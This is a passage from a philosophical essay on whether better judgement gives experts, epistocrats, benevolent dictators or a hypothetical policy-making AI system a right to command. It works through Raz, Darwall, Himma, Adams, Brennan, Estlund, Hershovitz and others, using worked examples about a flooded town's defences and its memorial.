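Mill's argument also fails when the expert knows the person's circumstances better than the person does. A blood test shows the pharmacist how well the patient's kidneys are working, which the patient cannot feel. The argument is stronger against laws, since a legislature that caps household debt can't know that one borrower is about to inherit a house.

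Part of Mill's case doesn't depend on who knows more. He held that a person with reasonable common sense does best to arrange his life in his own way, even if that way isn't the best in itself, because it is his. If Mill is right, choosing for oneself has some value apart from its results, and anyone who argues that the better judge should decide has to show that this value is small.

Conly's discussion of arranged marriage shows how she would handle such a value. She doesn't want psychologists to choose people's spouses, partly because even professionals can't predict which couples will be happy. They lack the data, and a marriage also depends on future events such as illness, money trouble and how the children turn out. A good enough matchmaker would remove this objection but not her other one. She thinks people in Western cultures value finding a partner for themselves, including the flirtations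 and the break-ups, so much that it is probably worth the risk of failure.

So Conly doesn't need an independence condition to keep the matchmaker from deciding, because she can count the loss of courtship as a harm. But this protection depends on people continuing to care about courtship, and she notes that romance mattered much less in choosing a spouse a few centuries ago. Raz can say that a woman has reason to choose her own spouse even if she is so used to obeying her father that she doesn't want to. On Conly's view, if the woman doesn't value choosing, it is hard to see what she loses by letting an accurate matchmaker decide. Readers who think she does lose something have a reason to prefer Raz's theory.

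### Government as a skill

For public decisions, the argument is much older. In Book 6 of *The Republic*, Plato imagines a ship whose captain is taller and stronger than the crew but slightly deaf, short-sighted and knows little about navigation. The sailors quarrel over who should steer, though none of them has learned navigation, and they are ready to cut to pieces anyone who says it can be taught. They drug the captain, take over the ship and feast on its stores. They call the true pilot a useless stargazer because he has studied the seasons, the stars and the winds.

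Readers usually take the captain to stand for the citizens and the sailors for the politicians who compete to manage them. Plato argues that governing takes skill, and that choosing a ruler for his popularity would be as foolish as choosing a pilot that way. He adds that people who need governing should go to someone who is able to govern, just as a sick man goes to the doctor's door.

The obvious reply is that a pilot knows how to reach a port, but the passengers or the owner decide which port to sail for. This repeats the objection about means and ends, and Plato has a bolder answer to it than Conly does. His philosophers know what justice and goodness are, so they are experts on which ends to pursue as well as how to achieve them. If such people existed, the objection would fail. But citizens would still have to identify them, and the sailors in the story can't tell a navigator from a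 stargazer.

The contemporary philosopher Richard Arneson reaches a more moderate conclusion without assuming that anyone has this kind of wisdom. In *Debate*, he agrees, with qualifications, that a legitimate government today must be democratic. But he thinks that when democracy is legitimate, it is because it produces better consequences for people over time than any feasible alternative. If some other system did better, he would have no further reason to keep democracy.

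Arneson's premise in *An argument against a basic right to democratic say* is that any right that gives one person significant power over the lives of others can be justified only by its effects. He argues that a right to an equal say in politics gives people such power, so nobody has a basic right to it, meaning a right that holds partly for reasons other than its effects.

One vote among millions is hardly significant power, but a majority has a great deal of it, and its members can't defend what they impose on everyone else by saying that they were only running their own lives. The patient can say that about her operation, so Arneson's premise doesn't support a doctor who wants to choose for her. If anything, the doctor's power over the patient would need justifying. In this respect, at least, the case for better judgement is stronger in politics than in personal decisions.

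### The right to competent decisions

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan asks readers to imagine a defendant whose jury ignored the evidence, didn't understand it or convicted him out of spite. Enforcing such a verdict seems unjust, even if the defendant is guilty. Brennan infers a competence principle, under which citizens have a right not to lose their liberty or property, or have their prospects seriously damaged, through decisions made by an incompetent body, or made incompetently or in bad faith by a competent one.

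Brennan then argues that electorates are often like the bad jury. Most voters know little about the policies they vote on, and since a single vote almost never changes the result, they have little reason to learn more. Yet their choices can start wars and cause recessions, which also harm people who voted sensibly and children who couldn't vote.

Unlike jurors, voters usually choose representatives, who then hire people who understand the policies, so an ignorant electorate can still get a fairly competent government. The competence principle gives stronger grounds for disqualifying people than for appointing them. Under it, jurors who slept through the evidence may not convict, but it doesn't follow that a law professor in the public gallery may. Brennan argues that incompetent people shouldn't have power over others, and that we should then use whichever system works best. He doesn't claim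 that knowledge by itself entitles anyone to rule.

He suspects this might be some form of epistocracy, a system that gives more political power to people who know more. One version weights votes by tested knowledge. Although Mill opposed paternalism, he also proposed extra votes for the better educated. These views are consistent because he thought of a vote as power over other people.

Suppose the flooded town must choose between building a wall and dredging the river, and that the wall would protect it better. All 1,000 adults may vote. Those who pass a test on basic facts about the town's finances and flood risks get three votes each, and the others get one. Of the 300 who pass, 210 favour the wall, as do 280 of the 700 who fail. With one vote each, the wall loses by 490 to 510. With weighted votes, it wins by 910 to 690. Every adult can still vote, and the town gets the better protection.

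### Who passes the test

The political philosopher David Estlund objects that people who pass a knowledge test may also differ from everyone else in other ways. If good schools are mostly open to one class or race, the test will give that group extra power, and its members may share biases that do more harm than their knowledge does good.

Suppose half of the town's residents live on the hill and half by the river, but 240 of the 300 people who pass the test live on the hill. Weighting then gives the hill 980 votes out of 1,600. The town votes on whether the riverside households should pay for the whole wall. Eighty per cent of hill residents are in favour, but only 10 per cent of riverside residents are, and in each district support is the same among those who passed the test and those who failed. With one vote each, the proposal loses by 450 to 550. With weighted votes, it passes by 846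 to 754. Here the test has only given more power to the people who won't have to pay, instead of bringing more knowledge into the decision as intended.

Brennan replies with evidence that people mostly vote for what they think is good for the whole country, so a skewed electorate needn't be selfish. He also argues that poor voters gain little from their votes if they don't know which policies would help them. To correct the skew, he suggests that everyone vote, take the test and record details such as income, race and sex. Statisticians would then estimate how the same population would have voted if everybody had answered every question correctly. In the town, they would count the hill and the riverside equally, and the proposal to charge the riverside would get 45 per cent and fail.

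This deals with differences that somebody has thought to record. Estlund objects that people who pass tests might also share a bias that nobody has identified yet. The statisticians must use the 60 riverside residents who passed to represent the other 440, and those 60 may be unusual in ways that no form records. Estlund also thinks that citizens don't have to prove that such a bias exists. On his view, a system of rule has to be acceptable to all reasonable points of view, and a reasonable person could suspect the bias and refuse to accept the test. Arneson wouldn't accept this standard, since he asks only which system has the best results. For him, a suspicion matters only to the extent that it is likely to be true or causes harmful resentment.

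### Experts with interests

Experts can also use a decision to benefit themselves or whoever pays them. The economist Edward Glaeser, as Conly reports, argues that legislators will therefore do a worse job of protecting people from their own mistakes than people do themselves. A buyer cares more about her own money than a legislator does. She also chooses a house more carefully than she chooses whom to vote for. And a lobbyist can win over a few hundred legislators more cheaply than the whole public.

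Conly grants that the buyer cares more, but points out that the buyer is also more tempted. She adds that lobbyists corrupt all kinds of legislation, and that we respond by trying to limit lobbying rather than by giving up on laws. This second reply is weaker than it looks, because it fits laws against theft better than limits on mortgages. Even a partly corrupt legislature is better than none if it reduces theft. But if no law limits mortgages, buyers decide for themselves, and Conly still has to show that a lobbied legislature would decide better.

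The same worry applies to the experts who advise lawmakers. In *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, Slater (2025) discusses a proposal to replace elected politicians with citizens chosen by lot, who would call on experts for advice. He reports Lachlan Umbers's objection that wealthy people could still get their way by paying for research that suits them. In *Democracy and the Dispersion of Power*, Bagg compares democracy with a more centralised "meritocratic" system and concludes that democracy's real advantage is that it disperses power.

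Bagg's argument is about consequences, so Arneson could accept it and keep his theory. If power corrupts experts, giving it to them will have worse results, and someone who cares only about results should oppose it. The worry about interests is a reason to doubt that actual experts would govern better, but it leaves open whether governing better would be enough to justify their power.

### An expert without these faults

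Slater imagines an AI system called Landru that designs laws using surveys and other data about what the whole population wants. People generally agree that its policies are far better than those of their politicians. Slater also stipulates that Landru respects rights and has no wish to dominate anyone. Eventually the citizens vote in a referendum to let it make all policy. Ignorance of what people want, bribes and a skewed electorate are no longer problems. Slater assumes all this to ask what would still be missing.

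His answer is authorization. Suppose an assistant orders new furniture for an employer who hasn't asked for it. Slater thinks the employer could rightly feel wronged, even if she would have ordered the same furniture the next day. If she had told the assistant to make such decisions, he would not have wronged her, but she still wouldn't have made the decision herself. Slater thinks the citizens under Landru are in much the same position. Although they chose to hand over lawmaking, they no longer choose their laws, and he thinks their autonomy as a group suffers.

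Someone who thinks better judgement is enough can reply that the employer has her furniture and has only missed out on ordering it herself. This seems convincing for furniture but less so for a marriage. Improving the assistant's taste doesn't settle the disagreement, which is about whether making a decision yourself is worth anything when someone else would have made it just as well.

Slater's own proposal is to let the AI system draft policies and have citizens vote on them, as long as they can understand the reasons for them. The citizens could then reject a good law. Brennan's defendant would object to that, as would a child in the town who is too young to vote and whose bedroom floods because the adults preferred to dredge the river.

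## The case that expertise gives no right to command

Citizens who vote down a good law may harm other people, but it doesn't follow that whoever drafted the law may impose it. David Estlund calls this kind of inference the expert-boss fallacy. Peter (2019), in *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise*, quotes Estlund's reply to the would-be ruler: "You may be correct, but what makes you boss?"

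The would-be ruler argues that because he knows better than other people what they ought to do, they must do what he tells them. This moves from a claim about knowledge to a claim about duty, so it needs another premise, presumably that anyone who knows better than other people what they should do has a right to direct them. Adding that premise makes the argument valid, so the question is whether the premise is true. Raz in effect accepts a qualified version, with an exception for decisions where choosing for oneself matters more than choosing correctly. Himma, Darwall and the philosopher N. P. Adams reject even the qualified version.

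Peter points out that expertise could be necessary for authority even if it isn't sufficient. Adapting another of Estlund's examples, she imagines a flight attendant who panics during an evacuation and yells random instructions that happen to be right. She thinks he has no legitimate authority, even if things turn out well. But a passenger who designs evacuation procedures for a living may know far more than a competent attendant, and few people would say this puts her in charge of the cabin.

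### Listening without obeying

Himma first considers how a sensible person would treat an expert who passes Raz's test. In his example, a doctor tells a patient to eat more fruit and vegetables, and she knows more about the patient's health than he does. If the patient treats her word as binding, he gives up acting on his own view of the reasons. He could instead give it great weight and follow it nearly always, but keep the final say. Himma thinks he should do this if the benefit is the same either way.

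Whether he does get the same benefit depends partly on which disagreements he acts on. Under the same assumptions as before, the pharmacist who is right nine times in ten and the patient who is right six times in ten will disagree in about 42 cases out of 100, and the pharmacist will be right in 36 of those. A patient who overrules the pharmacist in seven disagreements, picked roughly at random, will on average add six mistakes and correct one, leaving her with 85 right doses instead of 90. If she overrules the pharmacist only when she knows something the pharmacist doesn't, such as an old rash missing from her file, she could in principle reach 96. So keeping the final say helps only people who can tell which of their disagreements are worth acting on.

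Himma concedes much of this. When the gap in competence is wide, second-guessing a good doctor can be disastrous, and it may be prudent to treat her word as final. He is tempted to think that people can seldom second-guess an authority well, though he calls this an empirical question. But he notes that patients with cancer or AIDS often check a general practitioner's advice against recent research, and he thinks they should.

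This argument seems inconclusive, because it doesn't refute Raz's claim for people who can't check what the expert tells them, and most patients can't check a dose. But Himma has another argument, which works even if treating the expert's word as final would be entirely sensible.

### An adviser who is never wrong

Suppose an adviser is infallible about morality and always tells people to do exactly what it requires. She holds no office and nobody has agreed to obey her. If she tells a man to repay a debt, he must repay it, but only because he borrowed the money. Himma concludes that her directives repeat duties people already have. If the man keeps the money, he wrongs his creditor but commits no further wrong by disobeying the adviser.

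Authorities do sometimes change what people must do. Before a government picks a side of the road, nobody has a duty to drive on the left. Himma agrees that the government's announcement changes drivers' reasons, but only because other drivers will follow it. Someone who drives on the wrong side does wrong by endangering them, and it doesn't otherwise matter who made the announcement. By this reasoning, a false rumour that everyone believed would create the same duty.

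Being right about people's duties also doesn't entitle anyone to enforce them. If a boy steals from a neighbor, the neighbor has a complaint against him, but ordinarily only the boy's parents may punish him. Himma attributes this to the boy's duty to obey his parents. The neighbor may be a better judge of how boys should behave, but that doesn't oblige the boy to obey him. Himma adds that the normal justification thesis sets no limit on methods of enforcement, so a government that satisfied it could punish parking in front of a fire hydrant with death.

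Himma then compares two imaginary countries. In Coercia, officials always know what right reason requires and enact exactly that into law. They also consider their subjects an inferior race and ignore everything their subjects say. The subjects would overthrow them if they could. In Consentia, officials judge no better than anybody else, but the citizens elect them, can remove them and get a real hearing. If satisfying Raz's thesis is enough for legitimacy, Coercia's government is legitimate, while the thesis gives no support to Consentia's. Himma thinks this result is badly wrong.

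Raz's independence condition would take some decisions away from the Coercian officials, and Tucker relies on such limits to answer Himma's related complaint that the theory lets a state regulate even people's sex lives. But officials who confined themselves to drug doses and building codes, where it matters less who decides, could meet both of Raz's conditions and still despise everyone they governed. Raz allows that other moral considerations can count against an authority, so he could say that contempt is one of them, but then meeting his two conditions would not be enough to make an authority legitimate.

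### Who has a complaint

Darwall asks what happens when someone fails in a duty. If one man is standing on another's foot, the second can demand that he move, and can resent it if he doesn't. Star and Delmas explain that, for Darwall, bystanders can demand it too, as representatives of the moral community. He thinks authority always involves this kind of standing, so anyone who can give a person a duty to act can also hold that person to account for refusing.

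Knowing best doesn't seem to give anyone a right to command. Suppose a doctor at a dinner party warns a man with gout that port will make it worse, and he pours himself a glass anyway. He is being foolish, and she can say so. But he hasn't wronged her, and he hasn't wronged anyone else either, unless he owed it to somebody to stay well.

In Darwall's counterexample to Raz, he has reason to save for his retirement, apart from anything he owes to other people. A financial expert knows how to do this better than he does, and he would do best to treat her instructions as orders rather than advice. He also stipulates that the value of making his own choices doesn't outweigh the benefit of following her instructions. The case therefore seems to meet both the normal justification thesis and the independence condition, and Raz can't dismiss it, as he could the matchmaker's case, by saying that people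 should make such decisions for themselves. Yet the expert seems to have no authority over Darwall. If he spends the money on a boat, she may think him foolish, but he has broken no duty to obey her.

McBride (2011), in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, points out that the pension example doesn't depend on the rest of Darwall's theory. Raz himself holds that anyone who exercises authority appeals to a duty to obey. The example's independence helps Darwall, because his wider theory is harder to accept. He explains authority, accountability, valid demands and the reasons they create in terms of one another, and he holds that none of them can be derived from facts that involve none of them. Star and Delmas remark that this sounds circular, and that Darwall readily admits it. A reader who doesn't already share the view has little reason to accept it, but can still wonder what gives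 the pension expert a right to be obeyed.

### Raz's answer to Darwall

Raz agrees that the expert has no practical authority over Darwall, but denies that she passes his test. Once she has told Darwall which fund is best and he believes her, he knows it too. She no longer knows better than he does which fund to choose, so he gains nothing by treating her word as binding. McBride points out that this also assumes Darwall can know that she knows better. Otherwise he couldn't learn which fund is best just by hearing it from her.

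Raz concludes that expertise supports practical authority only in combination with something else, such as a need for coordination or a need for a definite boundary where the reasons support only a vague one. For example, there may be good reasons to set a speed limit somewhere between 40 and 50 but none to prefer a particular number in that range, so drivers have no correct limit to learn until someone with authority picks one.

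This reply saves the normal justification thesis but gives up what had looked like the easiest case for expert authority, the pharmacist's dose. A pharmacist who tells a trusting patient to take forty milligrams has also passed on all the patient needs to know, so the pharmacist is an adviser too. If Raz's reply is right, experts who deal with one person at a time will rarely have authority over that person, and he and Darwall disagree mainly about why.

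The reply also seems to imply that a patient can acquire a duty to obey just by being stubborn, which would be strange. If she believes what the pharmacist tells her about the right dose, she now knows it too and is free of the pharmacist's authority. But if she refuses to believe it, despite having every reason to, she still knows less and so seems to remain under that authority. Raz could say that she is free of it as long as she *could* share the knowledge. But he also holds that people must be able to know who their authorities are, so anyone who might be under an expert's authority could share the expert's knowledge by believing the expert. Knowing better would then never be enough for authority over anyone.

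### What the person in command must accept

Raz mostly considers whether it makes sense for the subject to obey. Adams, in *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, thinks this overlooks that the person giving the orders must also justify demanding that others rely on her whether or not they agree. Adams notes that when strangers tell smokers in the street to stop smoking, the smokers often respond with something like "Just who do you think you are?" The strangers are right about smoking, but they offend the smoker by claiming to outrank her on a question about her own life.

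Adams proposes four conditions that must all hold before one person has authority over another. The subject must already have a duty important enough to defeat her right to decide for herself. She must be more likely to fulfil that duty by following the other person's commands than by following her own judgement, which is roughly Raz's thesis narrowed from reasons to duties. The person in command must understand what she is demanding and accept responsibility for it. She must also be trustworthy, meaning competent and committed to the right reasons, and the more harm she could do, the more trustworthy she must be.

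The duty condition limits experts the most. Raz thinks that a legitimate authority can turn something a person merely had good reason to do into her duty. Adams thinks a good reason is not enough to ground authority. Because people constantly have reasons to do things, critics of Raz worry that his theory would put them under the authority of personal trainers, cooking instructors and reliable computers. An interior designer may have excellent ideas for someone's living room, and letting him in may be desirable, but he still needs the owner's permission. Consent can also create the missing duty, as when someone signs an employment contract. On Adams's theory, consent can ground authority without first passing some other test, which he considers an advantage over Raz's theory.

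His last two conditions can exclude an expert whom it would be rational to follow. Immanuel Kant's neighbours may have timed their day by his walk. If Kant didn't know this and stayed in bed one morning, they would have no complaint. If he had demanded that they rely on him, they could feel betrayed. Someone who gives orders has likewise told people to depend on her, and knows that they will. A brilliant pharmacist who treated every bad outcome as the patient's own problem might still be worth listening to, but would have no right to demand obedience. An AI system that cannot accept responsibility would be excluded for the same reason.

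Adams argues that irresponsible commanders lack authority, rather than having it and using it badly. He compares them to parents, who lose their powers over a child if they abuse the child. He doesn't require commanders to be virtuous, only to accept a minimum of responsibility for the people they direct.

### Wolff's anarchism

The more importance we give to deciding for oneself, the fewer duties can override it. Adams suggests that Robert Paul Wolff could be read as taking this view to its extreme. *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970) argues that people have a duty to be morally autonomous, and so to judge for themselves what they should do, and that authority necessarily conflicts with this duty. If Wolff is right, no amount of knowledge could give anyone a right to be obeyed.

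Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, distinguishes Wolff's claim from a milder kind of anarchism, which holds only that nobody has yet found a good argument for a duty to obey the law. Raz is close to the milder kind, as his piecemeal view of authority implies. He grants that autonomy matters as much as Wolff thinks, but rejects Wolff's claim, arguing that authority is compatible with autonomy.

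Gur replies that even if Raz's theory is correct, the tension remains, because one aspect of a person's autonomy gives way to another. A patient who does whatever the pharmacist says may have used her own judgement to decide whom to trust, but she no longer uses it to decide the dose.

If Gur is right that autonomy has aspects that can conflict, Wolff has a problem too, because a duty to be autonomous doesn't obviously forbid giving up some of one aspect for more of another. Wolff would have to show that judging each act for oneself always comes first, which is hard to believe when the act is taking a forty-milligram tablet. His worry is more convincing where obedience makes people stop feeling responsible. Gur cites the psychologist Stanley Milgram, whose volunteers gave what they believed were painful electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. Milgram thought that losing this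 sense of responsibility was the most far-reaching effect of submitting to authority. Adams can share the concern without becoming an anarchist, because he holds that a commander can take on responsibility without reducing the subject's.

Some philosophers extend the objection from commands to testimony. *Anscombe, Anarchism, and Authority* describes an argument that nobody can have a right to be believed about moral questions, because people have a duty to form their moral beliefs for themselves. This goes further than Estlund or Himma, who accept that a moral expert, if one existed, could expect people to listen carefully.

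### Peter's defence of expertise

Peter makes a more limited claim than Raz, that expertise can be one basis of political authority. She thinks Darwall draws too sharp a line between actions, for which people are accountable, and beliefs. Someone who ignores readily available evidence is open to blame for what she believes. Some beliefs are about what one has reason to do, so someone who should have believed an expert about such reasons might also be open to blame for not acting on them.

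By itself, this shows only that people can be at fault for ignoring an expert, not that the expert has a right to demand anything. Peter sees the gap, since she agrees that the pension expert merely gives advice, and she fills it with an idea from the philosopher David Enoch. If someone mentions that it is your grandmother's birthday, they point out a reason to call her that you already had. But drivers have a standing reason to stop if anyone steps onto a crossing, and a pedestrian *triggers* it by stepping out. Similarly, drivers have a standing reason to keep to whichever side of the road the others use. A government that picks the left triggers it and gives them a reason to drive on the left. The pension expert triggers nothing, because people have no standing reason to do whatever experts advise.

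Choosing which side of the road to drive on takes no expertise, so a public health agency in an epidemic would be a better example for a defence of expertise. Its scientists may know which of several quarantine rules would work, and once the agency orders one, everyone knows which rule to expect others to follow. But the scientists' knowledge seems to explain why the agency should choose the rule, while the need to act together explains why people have to comply. This is close to what Raz had already conceded to Darwall.

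Ehrenberg (2024) raises a different problem in *You Might be an Anarchist if*. If directives only trigger reasons that people already had, the law never creates new ones, which he counts as a form of philosophical anarchism. Peter might not mind the label much, since a driver on the wrong side of the road would still have a strong reason to move over.

Peter also thinks that expertise has narrow limits in politics. On abortion, climate change or social services, both the facts and the values are hard to establish, and people can validly contest what the experts claim. Some government decisions on these matters must still be legitimate, so she denies that legitimacy always requires expertise. Where expertise is lacking, she turns to Darwall's idea of mutual accountability. Two people in a conflict who can't tell which of them is right can still appoint an arbitrator and hold each other to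 the ruling. On her view, a government can lose legitimacy by ignoring good expertise or by claiming expertise that doesn't exist.

### A doctor on the path

Adams imagines two friends hiking far from any phone signal who find critically injured, unconscious strangers. One friend, a doctor, tells the other to press on a wound, but he would rather look for blankets. Most people will think he must do as she says. If neither friend had medical training, neither could give the other orders, so her knowledge clearly makes a difference. Adams concludes that doctors normally do have practical authority over laypeople in medical emergencies.

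Now suppose there are no strangers, and the friend has twisted his own ankle and wants to walk on it. The doctor's advantage over him in knowledge is as large as before. She can tell him he is being an idiot, but he doesn't seem obliged to sit down just because she said so. This is awkward for anyone who thinks better judgement is enough to give someone a right to command. Adams can explain the difference by the duty condition, because the friend had a duty to help the strangers but owes it to no one to rest his ankle.

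Raz can explain it differently. Two people treating several casualties have to divide the work, and the doctor's orders settle who does what. Treating the ankle requires no coordination, so once she has told him to rest it, he knows what she knows. But suppose there is only one casualty and the doctor has broken both wrists, so her friend must do everything. By the reasoning of Raz's reply to Darwall, she is then only an adviser, while Adams would still say she has authority.

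Himma could say that the friend's duty is to the casualty, and that the doctor only tells him how to fulfil it. To test this, suppose she orders him to raise the casualty's legs, he ignores her because he dislikes her tone, and it later turns out that raising them would have done no good. She would be right to be furious, but her complaint seems to be that he risked a stranger's life rather than that he disobeyed her. Himma's view fits that complaint well. Adams can accept it too, since he denies that people with authority are necessarily owed the obedience they can demand.

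Darwall would base the doctor's authority on the strangers' claim to help, which anyone present may press on their behalf. Peter reports that Darwall allows unequal authority where nobody could reasonably reject it, and it would be hard to object to letting the most competent person direct a rescue. Her knowledge would then be a reason to choose her for a role that exists because other people need help, though it might not be a sufficient one. Adams thinks that if she mainly wanted to study hiking injuries, her friend should not defer to her, though he could still look for useful information in what she says.

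### What experts may do without commanding

An expert without authority may still recommend, warn, argue and repeat herself. She may also write standards that other people have to meet. In Adams's example, a government without authority publishes a sound rule for storing industrial chemicals. People may have to follow the rule because it is a good guide to safe storage, even though the government has no right to demand their deference.

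Experts can also hold authority for reasons other than their expertise. A health inspector may close a kitchen because the legal system gives her office that power. She should know about food poisoning, and a good legal system will try to appoint people who do, but a microbiologist who happens to eat there can't close the kitchen. Adams adds that the inspector herself need not be especially trustworthy, as long as the institution behind her is trustworthy, including its rules to stop officials from abusing their positions.

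Finally, experts may decide their own actions. A pharmacist may refuse to dispense a dose that would probably kill the patient, and a surgeon may decline to perform an operation she thinks reckless. Neither is ordering the patient to do anything. But if there is only one pharmacy nearby, a refusal may be as decisive as an order. Denying experts a right to command does not limit this power. Limiting it would require a separate argument about what a sole supplier owes the people who depend on her.

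## Decisions a community must make for itself

A town council could let the panel of historians and sculptors choose the flood memorial, just as the law lets a health inspector close a kitchen. The panel would then have legal authority, which its knowledge alone couldn't give it. Some residents would still object because they think the town should choose how to remember its own dead, though they might admit that the panel has better judgement than they do and would listen politely to everyone.

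This resembles the couple's objection to the matchmaker, but the couple themselves decide whether to marry. In a town with 1,000 voters, each resident has only one vote, and as many as 499 may get a memorial they voted against. A resident who votes and loses may not have decided anything for herself. If the memorial is a reserved decision, one that the town should make even if its choice is somewhat less likely to be correct, the reason must involve what the residents do together.

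### Institutions that do a job and institutions people belong to

Cyr distinguishes two kinds of authority. People accept a functional authority because of its results. His main example is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes technical standards. If another body wrote better standards and everyone could switch to them easily, people would have little reason to stay loyal to ISO. People accept an existential authority because they belong to the group it speaks for and share its commitments. His example is the Catholic view of the Church as the mystical body of Christ. Most institutions fall somewhere in between. Cyr thinks citizens see a democratic government mainly as the voice of the people, but also expect it to be efficient.

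Cyr illustrates the difference with a minister who is convinced that her cabinet has made the wrong decision. As an individual, she might ask whether she will usually act better by following the cabinet. As a member, she is supposed to carry out the decision whether or not she agrees with it, so she has to ask whether she wants to remain a member at all. Cyr wants to show that her reasons depend partly on whether she thinks of herself as an "I" or as part of a "We". He doesn't say what she should do.

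Another of Raz's examples is less convincing. He says patriotism gives Americans a reason to accept the authority of Congress rather than the Canadian Parliament, regardless of which gives better guidance. But Congress can coordinate what Americans do and the Canadian Parliament can't, so Raz could explain Congress's authority without patriotism. Minority languages are a better example. Parents who speak one may know that their children would earn more if they grew up speaking the majority language, and still raise them in the minority language, because to them giving it up would mean denying who they are.

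The memorial raises both kinds of question. An engineer has to work out whether the stone will crack in frost and whether the foundations will hold on a flood plain, and residents have no reason to prefer a local one if an outsider is better. But suppose one design is a tall uncut stone bearing only the date of the flood, and the other is a low wall carved with the names of the dead. The panel prefers the stone because it is better sculpture and will move visitors who never knew anyone in the town. Most residents want the names. By choosing the wall, they decide what the town will say in public about the people it lost. If the panel chose the wall for them, they would get the names without having made that decision themselves.

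Cyr's distinction also explains why arguments about such choices often remain unresolved. A council official cites the panel's excellent record, and a resident replies that its members aren't local. Neither has answered the other, because the official is treating the choice as functional and the resident is treating it as existential.

We cannot use the distinction to decide which of them is right, however. Cyr says he is describing how people think about authority, and that an institution's kind depends on how people see it. Two institutions with identical rules could be of different kinds. But people can be wrong about what they are entitled to decide. A town might become so attached to its old well that it treats any outside inspection as an insult, but its attachment wouldn't give the majority a right to serve contaminated water to other people's children.

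Not everyone whom a group counts as a member accepts that description. Cyr notes that this raises questions about imposed identities and about how people can leave a group. If a family doesn't want their daughter's name on the wall, it is hard to see how a vote by the other residents could make that decision theirs. To show that the town may choose its memorial, we need a moral argument as well as a description of how the residents feel.

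### Why deciding together might matter

Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that a group's decisions can bind the people who made them. A football team can decide which tournament to enter, and a husband and wife can decide where to live. He sees no reason in principle why a political community should be different. He thinks Raz's questions about what justifies some people in ruling others fit democracy badly, because in an ideal democracy people bind themselves.

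He then points out that we judge governments differently from other experts. A guitar student doesn't care whether her teacher learned from academic research or from years of giving lessons, as long as her playing improves. But people object when a government makes important decisions in secret, even if the decisions are good.

Hershovitz concludes that "making decisions together can be more important than getting them right", and he gives several reasons. Governments shape so much of people's lives that someone with no part in government has less control over her own life. Moral experts, if they exist at all, are harder to identify than medical ones, so treating people as equals requires giving them an equal part in moral decisions that affect everyone. Justice may also require a society to share political power fairly.

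The first reason gives fairly weak support to a vote on the memorial, because a memorial hardly affects how people organise their lives. The second seems much stronger. The sculptors know more than the residents about how stone weathers and how people respond to a shape, but not about what the town owes its dead. If the panel's preference for the uncut stone depends on a view about that, its members have no special claim to decide.

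Hershovitz also limits his claim by accepting that a fair procedure that kept producing disasters would undermine the autonomy and respect that made it worth having. He leaves open how far people who lose a vote must go along with the result. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whom he follows on this point, asks them not to ignore the law or look for ways to nullify it, though they may try to repeal it. A resident who wanted the uncut stone would presumably have to pay her share of the wall and leave it undamaged, but she could keep saying that it was ugly.

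### The expert dictator

Tucker summarises Hershovitz's objection as being that the normal justification thesis "fails to deny legitimacy to rational and expert dictators". Suppose such a dictator runs the town. Unlike Himma's officials in Coercia, she likes her subjects and takes great care over their interests. She sets the budget, plans the streets and chooses the memorial better than the residents would. She never asks them anything, because she doesn't need to. By the normal justification thesis alone, she has authority over them.

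Tucker would instead aim this complaint at Raz's limits on jurisdiction, and there is good reason to agree, because the independence condition is what should rule out the dictator's authority. But that condition compares conforming to reason with deciding for *oneself*, which is a natural comparison for someone choosing a husband. A resident with one vote in 1,000 barely decides anything for herself, so by this measure she loses very little when the dictator takes over. The residents seem to lose something they had together, which Raz's statement of the condition doesn't mention.

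Kruger (2015), in *The Phenomenon of Political Authority*, imagines a wise ruler who works out in advance what every member of a community should do in every case. On his reading, nothing in Raz's theory rules this out. Getting things right can matter more than deciding for oneself on any given occasion, so it could matter more on every occasion, and the subjects would then never decide anything.

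Suppose the town makes 100 decisions a year, and on each one the dictator's better judgement is worth slightly more than the residents having a say. If we compare the two values one decision at a time, she should make all 100. But losing the last decision is presumably much worse for the residents than losing the first, because it leaves them with nothing to decide. Comparing the values separately for each decision leaves out this difference.

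Kruger thinks that total rule of this kind would not be political authority, which on his account exists only where people who disagree exchange reasons as members of a community and then settle what to do. A defender of the dictator would probably be willing to drop the word "political", so Kruger's remedy is more useful than his definition. He would accept the normal justification thesis only with the added condition that authority be exercised in a way consistent with its subjects' autonomy and equality. He recognises that this brings Raz's theory close to hybrid theories, which judge a government by both its procedures and its results.

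### Identical results, different procedures

Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that results can explain only part of democratic authority. He considers citizens who always vote for the party they think will govern best but have never voted for a winner. They must believe every election has produced the wrong outcome, yet they can still accept the winners' authority because the elections were held on terms fair to everyone.

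Raz could reply that a government's authority depends on whether its decisions are sound, and that a voter who always loses may be wrong to think they are unsound. She might suspect this herself. So this example shows that people accept governments they disagree with, but it doesn't rule out soundness as the reason they should.

A second example avoids this problem. Rondel points out that if democracy has authority only because of its results, then highly accurate anonymous polling that did equally well would have just as much authority. Suppose the town cancels the vote on the memorial and relies on a survey that always identifies the design that would have won. The residents get the same wall, so on a theory that considers only results, they have lost nothing. Yet they seem to have supplied information for a decision that somebody else made.

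Rondel claims that democratic authority depends on both fairness and results. Tossing a coin between the two designs would be perfectly fair, but he remarks that a fair procedure can be ludicrous. He agrees with Raz that voters should try to find the right answer. If fairness were all that mattered, nobody would have any reason to agonise over how to vote.

He also asks whether democratic decisions are sound because people choose them, or whether people choose them because they are sound. The answer seems to differ between the town's flood defences and its memorial. A flood wall that is too low will be too low however the town votes. But part of the point of a memorial is that a community has chosen to remember people in a particular way, so a design can become more fitting because the residents chose it. They could still choose badly, for instance by picking a design with no room for all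 the names. But on this view, the panel's advantage is smaller than it first appeared, because the panel can't fully judge the designs before the town has chosen.

### The service theorist's best reply

In a reply that Rondel quotes, Raz says that if people really have a duty to obey whoever wins a majority, this "simply shows that the conditions of the service conception are met" by whoever wins. He also allows that some democratic governments may get their limited authority partly from expressing people's standing as free and autonomous agents.

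Applied to the memorial, the reply would be that the residents have reason to honour their dead together, as equals. A vote can help them do this, whereas the panel would prevent it by choosing for them. So once we count all the reasons that apply to the residents, the vote passes the normal justification thesis and the panel fails it, despite the panel's better judgement. The expert dictator fails for the same reason.

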